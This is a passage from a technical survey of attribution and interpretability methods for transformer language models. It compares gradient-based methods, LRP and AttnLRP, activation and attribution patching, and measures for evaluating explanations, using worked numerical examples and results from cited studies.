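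Other results are more favourable to integrated gradients. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find tokens for steering a model's behaviour, reports that they were the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, on both language models and models that also take images. In Achtibat and colleagues' replacement test, integrated gradients scored 1.23 on film reviews and 4.05 on Wikipedia, well above gradient × input but below AttnLRP. The favourable and unfavourable results are consistent if integrated gradients improve on a single gradient but are still weakened by the unnatural path.

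One remedy is to choose a path that stays closer to real word embeddings, as a 2024 method called uniform discretized integrated gradients does. Another is to train the model on the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses a diffusion language model, which learns by predicting masked tokens at every position. Its baseline is the mask embedding, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. Most current language models generate text from left to right and have no such embedding, so using zeros or padding tokens as their baseline is still a guess at how to represent missing information.

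### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the embeddings *m* times and averages the gradients:

$$SG_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_j} f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Like integrated gradients, SmoothGrad needs *m* forward and *m* backward passes. It is designed to reduce noise in the gradients, so it does little about saturation. In the example with two damning words, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves practically every sample on the flat part, and both words still score zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8 percent of the samples reach the slope and each word scores about 0.08. More noise would help further but would move the embeddings away from those of any real word.

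SmoothGrad can score poorly even after tuning. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the best noise level on part of each dataset and used 20 samples, and SmoothGrad scored −2.22 on Wikipedia, worse than random. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves out both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients because someone who needs an explanation usually has no known answer to use for tuning the noise or the baseline.

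### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$, the rule is:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Activation functions pass relevance back unchanged, and normalisation layers are treated as division by a constant, which avoids the loss of relevance that occurs there with gradient × input. The procedure needs one forward and one backward pass.

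Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants and sending all relevance through the value vectors. In the one-head example, this again gives 0.055, −0.45, 0.60 and 0.

Achtibat and colleagues objected that this ignores how a token attracted its weight in the first place. Their variant, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then sends the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys:

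$$R_{z_j} = z_j \Bigl(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_k R_{a_k}\Bigr)$$

In the example, the values and the weights each receive 0.028 for the start token, −0.225 for "not", 0.30 for "good" and 0 for "film". The softmax rule changes the weights' scores to −0.049, −0.099, 0.193 and 0. The start token now gets a small positive score for its content and a negative one for the attention it takes from the other tokens. Some relevance is also lost, since the weights' scores total 0.103 and only 0.045 reaches the pre-softmax scores. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input. In their test, earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve relevance produced values as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's values stayed between −4 and 4.

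Under this rule, adding 1 to all four pre-softmax scores changes the relevance that reaches the score of "not" from −0.099 to −0.339, even though the weights stay the same. Two models that compute the same function can therefore get different explanations. You et al. prove a related failure of the half-and-half split, whose relevances depend on how the factors are grouped. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Gradient and erasure scores don't depend on the grouping.

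You and colleagues also tested which variant comes closer to leave-one-out on BERT. On single sentences from film reviews, the average correlation with the leave-one-out scores was 0.52 with constant attention, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On full reviews, the correlations were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. These correlations are low for methods that others use as references for attention. Part of the reason may be that the paper scales each set of scores to sum to 1 before correlating. If that means dividing by a signed total, a negative total would reverse the scores. The erasure scores in the one-head example sum to −0.018, so "good" would come out negative. The leave-one-out scores also depend on masking, which You and colleagues acknowledge may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

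Achtibat and colleagues found the opposite ranking with LLaMA 2, where AttnLRP did better in the replacement test. In their example of a question about a passage on Mount Everest, LRP with constant attention strongly highlights the start token, while AttnLRP highlights the number that answers the question. This example is only one heat map, and the two studies used different models and tests, so neither result settles how to treat attention.

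### Cost on large models

| Method | Passes for one output token, with *n* input tokens | Free choices | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | *n* + 1 forward | how to remove a token, logit or probability | unnatural inputs, redundant tokens |
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | measure of size | saturation, noise, no sign |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | few | saturation, noise |
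| Integrated gradients | *m* forward, *m* backward | baseline, path, number of steps | unnatural inputs along the path |
| SmoothGrad | *m* forward, *m* backward | noise level, number of samples | saturation, unnatural inputs |
| LRP, constant attention | 1 forward, 1 backward | rule for each kind of layer | ignores what sets the weights |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | rule for each kind of layer | depends on how the code groups operations |

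The ranking of methods by compute changes when the output is long. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, with a separate heat map for each answer token, erasure needs 1,001 forward passes, because each run on the prompt and answer gives the logits of all 200 answer tokens at once. A gradient or LRP needs one forward pass but 200 backward passes. Integrated gradients with 100 steps need 100 forward and 20,000 backward passes. Explaining the sum of the answer's logits would cut this to 100 of each, but would give only one heat map for the whole answer.

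Memory also limits backward passes on large models, since each backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues reduce memory use by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest. LRP then needs a second forward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers.

LRP used to need special code for every architecture. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that ordinary gradient × input returns the LRP or AttnLRP scores after a few changes to the forward computation that leave its output the same. This method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP's rules to the graph of operations that gradient software already records, so the same code can work on any model.

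A backward pass also gives a score for every head and neuron. Erasure has to be repeated for each one, so a full search of a large model takes a lot of compute.

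## Patching activations to measure what attention heads do

Erasure and gradient methods mostly score the words in a text. Testing a claim about one attention head requires changing what that head does and measuring the effect on the output, as activation patching does.

### The procedure on one example

The method needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a counterfactual prompt with a small change that makes a different answer correct. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" form such a pair. Both should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match.

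1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "are" and "is".
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the chosen activation with the stored one, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Divide the drop in the logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$P = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

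A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it moved the model all the way to its answer for the other prompt. Dividing by the gap puts different prompts on one scale, but it also inflates noise when the gap is small.

Suppose a head in the last layer attends from the final position to only two tokens, the subject noun and "cabinet". One unit of attention weight on "keys" adds 5 to the logit difference, while one unit on "key" or "cabinet" subtracts 5. On the clean prompt, the weights are 0.8 on "keys" and 0.2 on "cabinet", so the head adds 4 − 1 = 3. On the counterfactual prompt, they are 0.6 on "key" and 0.4 on "cabinet", so the head adds −3 − 2 = −5. The rest of the model adds 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the counterfactual prompt, so the logit differences are 4 and −6, a gap of 10. Patching the head's counterfactual output into the clean run lowers the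 logit difference by 8, from 4 to 1 − 5 = −4, so the head scores 8/10 = 0.8.

### Output, pattern or single edge

The experimenter can also replace only part of what the head does. All the changes below are to the clean run.

| Change | Head adds | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| counterfactual output | −5 | −4 | 0.8 |
| counterfactual attention pattern, clean values | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
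| counterfactual values, clean attention pattern | −5 | −4 | 0.8 |
| weight on "keys" set to 0 after the softmax | −1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "keys" masked before the softmax | −5 | −4 | 0.8 |

A heat map showing 0.8 on "keys" suggests that the head read something important from that position. Cutting that one edge, as in the last two rows, tests this directly. Replacing the head's output tests only whether the head matters, regardless of where it reads from.

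Replacing the whole attention pattern tests whether the difference between the two patterns explains the difference between the two answers, so it is not a direct test of a heat map. If the head had used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on both prompts, this test would give exactly 0, even though the head relies on reading the subject.

The two versions of the edge test give different results here. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax removes only the contribution from "keys". Masking "keys" before the softmax shifts its weight to "cabinet", so the score also includes what the head does when it can't attend to the subject. The first version is closer to what a heat map is meant to show.

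Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, split each head into its query, key, value and output at every token position and patch each one separately. Patching a query changes the weights one position gives to all the others, and patching a key changes the weights one position receives. They include the output because a query may be the same on both prompts, and patching it then does nothing.

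A high score doesn't show that a head computed the answer itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Weight Patching* that a component can look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components.

### Choices that change the result

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, note that the counterfactual prompt essentially defines the task. For multiple-choice questions, they use one kind of counterfactual that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes its content. The first can locate where the model handles the letter, and the second where it handles the answer itself.

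Some experimenters replace the activation with zero or with its average over many prompts, which doesn't require a counterfactual prompt. In the example, the score is 0.3 with zero, 0.4 with the average of the head's two outputs, and 0.8 with the counterfactual output. Zero and the average may never occur on a real prompt, so the definition that Kramár and colleagues use excludes both.

The direction of patching matters too. The procedure above puts counterfactual activations into the clean run, which is often called noising. Denoising puts clean activations into the counterfactual run and measures how much of the clean answer returns. The two agree for the head's output, where denoising raises the logit difference from −6 to 2, again 8 out of 10. But the attention pattern scores 0.2 under noising and 0 under denoising. In the counterfactual run, "key" and "cabinet" both subtract 5, so it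 makes no difference how the head divides its weight between them.

Kramár and colleagues describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to recover the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary. The difference is clearest when heads are redundant. If either of two heads can supply the plural, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one changes nothing.

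The last choice is the output measure. Wong and colleagues use the logit of the clean answer alone, and Kramár and colleagues use its log probability. Unlike a logit difference, the clean answer's logit also increases when a head raises the logits of the clean and competing answers equally. But Kramár and colleagues point out that the logit difference depends on the choice of competing answer, which may be arbitrary if several continuations are plausible.

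Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's importance. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded only to one name, and such a component gets a low average even if it matters a lot for that name.

### Attribution patching as a first-order approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. Neel Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

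Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the counterfactual activation minus the clean one. A Taylor expansion of the exact effect gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. This is gradient × input with the counterfactual activation as the baseline instead of zero. Two forward passes supply $\delta$ for every activation in the model, and one backward pass supplies every gradient.

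The estimate is exact if the model's output changes linearly with the patched activation, as it does for the output of the example head. It can fail badly for queries and keys, because they act through the softmax. Suppose the head's weight on "keys" is 0.99 on the clean prompt and a counterfactual query lowers it to 0.5. Each unit of weight that moves from "keys" to "cabinet" lowers the model's output by 10 logits, so the exact effect is a drop of 4.9. Before the softmax, the lead of "keys" over "cabinet" falls from about 4.6 to 0. The slope of the weight on the clean prompt is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.0099 × 4.6 × 10, or about 0.46, which is less than a tenth of the true effect.

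Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope along the whole path from the clean activation to the counterfactual one. Because of completeness, the result approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows. In the example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps already gives 4.9. The baseline is less arbitrary here than it is for input text, since the endpoint comes from a real prompt. However, the method takes a lot of computation, because every head needs its own path.

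Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the counterfactual query or key, then multiply the true change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so they don't need the path. In the example this gives 0.49 × 10 = 4.9. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

Their second correction addresses cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head directly adds 10 to the answer's logit but subtracts 9 through its effect on later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. To disrupt such cancellations, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call attribution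 patching with both corrections AtP\*.

### How closely the estimates follow exact patching

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes it took to find the activations with the largest true effects, checking candidates from the top of each estimated ranking. Plain attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried, and the corrections improved it further, mostly through the query and key fix. They evaluated only the rankings and did not check whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

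In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked the sizes of the estimated effects. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a second-order correction, which adds the term $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$ and requires one more backward pass. A five-step version applies the correction repeatedly along the path. In the table's name task, a model has to finish a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

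| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

Across the paper's fourteen combinations of model and task, the error of attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69 percent. According to the paper's text, a single-step second-order correction removes 72 to 90 percent of the error on attention heads, but most of the reductions in its main table are smaller, some only about 5 percent. On Pythia 410M, the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual task, even integrated gradients left an error of 41 percent. In theory they converge on the exact effect, so either ten steps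 were far too few there, or something other than curvature separates the two measurements.

Errors of this size can change which heads a study finds. Zhang and Wang describe a head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th. Across all heads, the rank correlation between attribution patching and exact patching (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.35 on Pythia 410M to 0.72 on Gemma 2 2B.

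They also propose flagging estimates that may be inaccurate by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components were that far off.

The largest contrast between models comes from robotics. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. In several layers of π0.5, attribution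 patching put the effect of a reversed direction near zero, where exact patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving out the direction changes raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097. The two models differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference is responsible. Attribution patching on a new model therefore needs to be checked against some exact measurements from that model.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that a few exact measurements can also correct the remaining estimates. In its GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured some heads exactly on calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its estimates on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the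 error of the averaged effects by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models. On the name task, it raised the error by 52 percent in one of them, probably because the calibration favoured heads with large estimates.

### Self-repair and the GIM correction

Even exact patching can underestimate a component's effect, because the rest of the model may compensate for the change. Earlier studies traced this self-repair to feed-forward blocks, to backup heads that take over when another head fails, and to layer normalisation, which scales up the remaining signals when one disappears.

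*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another source of compensation, inside the attention head itself. In its example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Masking the first position before the softmax moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Masking the second position alone also leaves the output unchanged, but masking both lowers it.

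Gradients miss the two positions for the same reason. The gradient for a position's pre-softmax score depends on the difference between that position's value and the head's weighted average, which is close to zero when the heavily weighted positions hold the same value. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the example, the average is 0.98 and the gradient for the first position's score is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098, although the gradient for its weight is 1. Edin and colleagues report this kind of self-repair on all inputs and in all the models they tested.

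Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications or GIM, changes three things in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The gradient is then about 0.042, four times as large, before any rescaling by the temperature.
- Like LRP, it treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, so that other components don't appear to compensate there.
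- It halves gradients where two factors depend on the same input. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the product of query and key is 12 × 15 = 180. Gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the input once through each factor.

Edin and colleagues tested the methods in Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Removing the tokens that each method ranked highest lowered the output by 0.69 for GIM and 0.18 for gradient × input, a drop they call comprehensiveness. Keeping only those tokens lowered it by 0.23 for GIM and 0.71 for gradient × input, and here a smaller drop is better. AttnLRP beat GIM on several other combinations of model and dataset. The temperature change sometimes made Qwen 2.5 1.5B worse, and Edin and colleagues could not explain why. They also concede that the change alters the backward pass in other ways, so the gains may not come from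 undoing self-repair.

GIM matches single-head patching poorly. Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on the name task, its error was 55 percent, compared with 18 percent for attribution patching. But GIM estimates a different quantity, the effect of changing several components together. Edin and colleagues defend this choice with Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him, so stopping one soldier changes nothing, yet both are responsible. Edin and colleagues do not credit a component that starts to contribute only after another one fails.

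Self-repair can therefore make correct attention weights look wrong. In the three-position example, a heat map gives the first two positions 0.5 each. Masking either one alone gives it a score of zero, but masking both shows that the head's whole output depended on them.

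## Choosing a known answer and a measure of agreement

Because of self-repair, a disagreement between attention weights and erasure doesn't show which is wrong. A known answer gives an independent check. The benchmark's designer has to choose where that answer comes from and how to measure a score's distance from it, and either choice can change which method ranks first.

### Where known answers come from

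| Kind | Example | What it is an answer about | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | words that readers mark as the reason for a review's verdict | the world: what people accept as evidence | the model may reach the same verdict from other words |
| Grammar | the subject that decides between "is" and "are" | the world: the rules of a language | the model may use a nearby noun instead, and labels may be wrong |
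| Planted clue | a nonsense word that experimenters add to every training text of one class | the model, once a test shows that it relies on the clue | one conspicuous word is easier to find than ordinary evidence |
| Built-in circuit | a small transformer whose weights someone wrote by hand, or trained to follow a set algorithm | the model | it may work unlike models that come out of ordinary training |
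| Laboratory experiment | amino acids that touch in a protein's measured structure | the world: physical or biological facts | the model may predict well without using the measured fact, and measurements contain errors |

If the known answer comes from human judgment, grammar or biology, attention may score low only because the model doesn't use the evidence that answer is based on. The experimenter has to check first whether it does, for example by swapping "key" for "keys" to see whether the prediction changes.

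Labels also contain mistakes. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses an automatic parser, which is not always right, to find each verb's subject in 29,000 agreement sentences from real text. An earlier agreement benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. *A Close Look* scores only sentences on which the model chose the correct verb form. This removes the clearest cases of a model ignoring the grammar, but a model can also choose correctly for the wrong reason.

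Planted clues can give a known answer about which words a model uses. Suppose experimenters shuffle the labels of a set of reviews, so that the text no longer predicts them, and then add one nonsense word to every review labelled positive and another to every review labelled negative. A model that correctly classifies new reviews prepared the same way must be using those two words. A circuit built into the model gives a more exact answer, which can identify heads and connections as well as words. But a model trained to follow one algorithm may still have a second route to the same output, so experimenters need to check that disabling the intended circuit breaks the behaviour. Circuits that researchers find by patching an ordinary model give a weaker answer, because they depend on the counterfactual prompts and the output measure.

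### What each measure rewards

Rank correlation compares two complete lists of scores, such as attention weights and erasure scores. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d_i$ between a token's two ranks. Kendall's uses the number of token pairs that the lists put in the same order, $C$, and in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

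Both run from −1 to 1 and give a lot of weight to tokens that hardly matter. If only five tokens in a 200-token review affect the verdict, 18,915 of the 19,900 token pairs consist of two unimportant tokens, so Kendall's coefficient depends mostly on the order of near-zero effects.

Other measures look only at whether a score finds the tokens in the known answer:

- Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that belong to the answer. It ignores the order within the top *k* and everything below it.
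- The pointing game gives 1 if any of the top *k* tokens belongs to the answer and 0 otherwise, so a single hit is enough.
- Mean reciprocal rank takes 1 divided by the rank of the best-placed answer token and averages this over texts. It also ignores every answer token after the first hit.
- Relevance mass is the share of all positive scores that falls on the answer. It rewards concentrated scores, so squaring every score can raise it without changing the ranking.
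- Per-token sign accuracy counts a token as correct if it is in the answer and has a positive score, or is outside and has a zero or negative one.
- AUROC is the chance that a random member of the answer outscores a random non-member. Researchers mostly apply it to heads and other components.

AUROC can be high even when the top of the ranking is useless. Suppose 10 of a model's 144 heads form the circuit, and a method ranks ten other heads first and the circuit heads next. Each circuit head still outscores 124 of the 134 heads outside the circuit, so the AUROC is 0.93, but the top-10 overlap is zero. Some fields and benchmarks have their own measures, such as alignment error rate in translation and the circuit measures in MIB.

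Per-token sign accuracy is a poor measure for almost every attribution method. In the agreement test, random scores got 0.500 on the smaller BERT, AttnLRP got 0.376 and the plain gradient got 0.041. The plain gradient's scores are never negative, so they are right only on the tokens inside the answer, about 4 percent of the text. Raw attention has the same problem because its weights are always positive. A method that scored every token zero would get about 0.96.

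Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need no known answer. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output as the experimenter deletes the highest-scoring tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when the model keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, and lower is better:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \text{ without top } k)\bigr], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(\text{top } k \text{ only})\bigr]$$

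Studies choose the steps differently. Liu and colleagues use the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, while Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every possible *k*. The deletion curve plots the output against the number of deleted tokens. A small area under this curve and a high comprehensiveness both mean that the output fell quickly.

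### Scoring the one-head example

The table ranks the tokens of the one-head example by the absolute size of their deletion effects on the logit for "positive" and by the two attention-based scores.

| Token | Rank by deletion effect | Rank by raw weight | Rank by norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| not | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| good | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| film | 4 | 4 | 3 |

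For raw weights, the squared rank differences sum to 6, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. For norm-weighted attention, the squared differences sum to 4, which gives 0.6. Kendall's coefficient is 0.33 for both because each score puts four of the six pairs in the right order.

The rest of the next table uses "not" and "good" as the known answer. Deletion stops when one token is left, because a head with nothing to attend to has no output. The last column shows the average over random scores.

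| Measure | Raw weights | Norm-weighted attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Pointing game, top token | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Relevance mass | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Per-token sign accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, over tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
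| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.20 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Norm-weighted attention does better than raw weights on most measures based on the known answer, but worse than both raw weights and random on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The disagreement comes from the word "not", which belongs in the known answer because it affects the verdict. Deleting it first raises the logit, and comprehensiveness counts any rise as a failure. Attention multiplied by its gradient ranks "good" first and "not" last, and its comprehensiveness is 1.97, the highest any ranking can reach.

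The correlations also depend heavily on how the experimenter treats signs and the start token. If the deletion effects keep their signs, Spearman's coefficient falls to 0 for raw weights and −0.2 for norm-weighted attention, which puts raw weights ahead. If the experimenter drops the start token before ranking, the coefficient is 1.0 for raw weights and 0.5 for norm-weighted attention. Published studies differ on both choices. Four tokens are also far too few for a reliable correlation, since nine of the 24 possible rankings give a coefficient of 0.4 or more and five give 0.6 or more.

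### Grading erasure with an erasure test

Erasure would get a perfect correlation in this example, because the deletion effects are the erasure scores. Zhou and Shah state as a theorem that, in general, erasure is optimal both for rank correlation with single deletions and for how often deleting the top token flips the model's decision. They ask why anyone who trusts those measures would use a different method.

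One answer is that deleting one token at a time misses redundant words. Comprehensiveness avoids this by deleting several tokens at once, but the same question applies to it. Zhou and Shah searched directly for the ranking with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on sentences of about 19 words. To limit computation, they used beam search, which builds the ranking one token at a time and keeps only the 100 best partial rankings.

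| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME (a linear model fitted to perturbed copies of the text) | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Erasure | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Erasure is optimal for single deletions, but here it scores slightly worse than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. Even two deletion tests can therefore rank the same methods differently.

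Zhou and Shah don't conclude that deletion tests are worthless. They argue that every measure defines an explanation, the one that maximises it, and that every explanation method defines a measure. Their search also did competitively on tests with known answers, so it had not simply exploited the deletion measure. But comparing attention with erasure on a deletion measure reveals little, because erasure already works by deletion. A test with a known answer, or with a different intervention such as swapping a word, gives a fairer comparison.

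### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Bastings and Filippova make the usual complaint about deletion tests, that the output may fall only because the input looks strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this too weak. They see no ambiguity for a single trained model, since the experimenter replaced the words and the prediction changed. They object instead to where the model's response comes from. For example, a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary receives the same input whenever its word is replaced with the mask token. That input never occurred in the fine-tuning data, and the model's prediction for it depends on the random starting weights and other training settings, yet every erasure score uses that prediction.

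The choice of replacement can also change how methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier deletion tests in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the value that replaced the removed features. Liu and colleagues reduce their dependence on any one choice by averaging results over three: deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and substituting the mask token.

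Soft perturbation is gentler. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows a flaw in the standard version, which is that a method with larger scores keeps more words. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 keep two of four tokens on average. Squaring them leaves the ranking unchanged but keeps only 1.3. The paper raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a set value π:

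$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With π = 0.5, an α of 0.5 turns the squared scores back into the originals, and the two methods tie, as they should. The paper repeats the test for many values of π and plots a curve. It also runs the test both with attention recomputed on the changed input and with the original attention held fixed. The second version isolates what the words contribute as content, so it is less suited to testing what sets the attention weights. Both versions use zero embeddings, so neither fully removes the problem of unnatural inputs.

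Retraining on the altered texts makes them normal input for the model. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The experimenter removes the features that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A large fall means that the method found the useful features. Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than random removal.

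Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of this result to negative scores. Suppose a topic classifier labels an article about football finance as sport. The word "shares" lowers the logit for sport, so it gets a negative score and stays in the text when the top-scoring words are removed. A new model trained on the remaining text can then learn that such words often appear in articles about sport, and its high accuracy makes a good explanation look bad. The same group tested two changes on images, using integrated gradients with 90 percent of the features removed. Keeping the top-scoring features instead of removing them gave accuracy over 20 percent higher than ROAR. Removing features by the absolute size of their scores gave the lowest accuracy, 6 percent below random removal.

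This matters for attention because raw and norm-weighted attention scores have no sign, so ROAR already removes tokens by absolute size when it uses them. Comparing them with signed gradient scores would therefore favour attention for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Ranking every method by absolute size removes that advantage.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because the experimenter must explain every training example and then train a new model for every method. Cai and colleagues instead fine-tune only the classifier's last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the epochs, which is 100 times faster than their full retraining version. Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the model being explained, because a fully retrained model can learn to use redundant words that the original ignored.

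Hase and colleagues instead change how the original model is trained. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with most of its tokens replaced at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. Experimenters can then test individual explanations of the model they trained, which ROAR can't do because it only evaluates explanations in aggregate. Only people who control the training can use this method, though, and applying it to an existing model changes the model being studied.

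### Comparing deletion curves across models

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) explains why attention isn't necessarily more faithful in a model where its comprehensiveness is 0.90 than in one where it is 0.75. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the output over all deletion steps.

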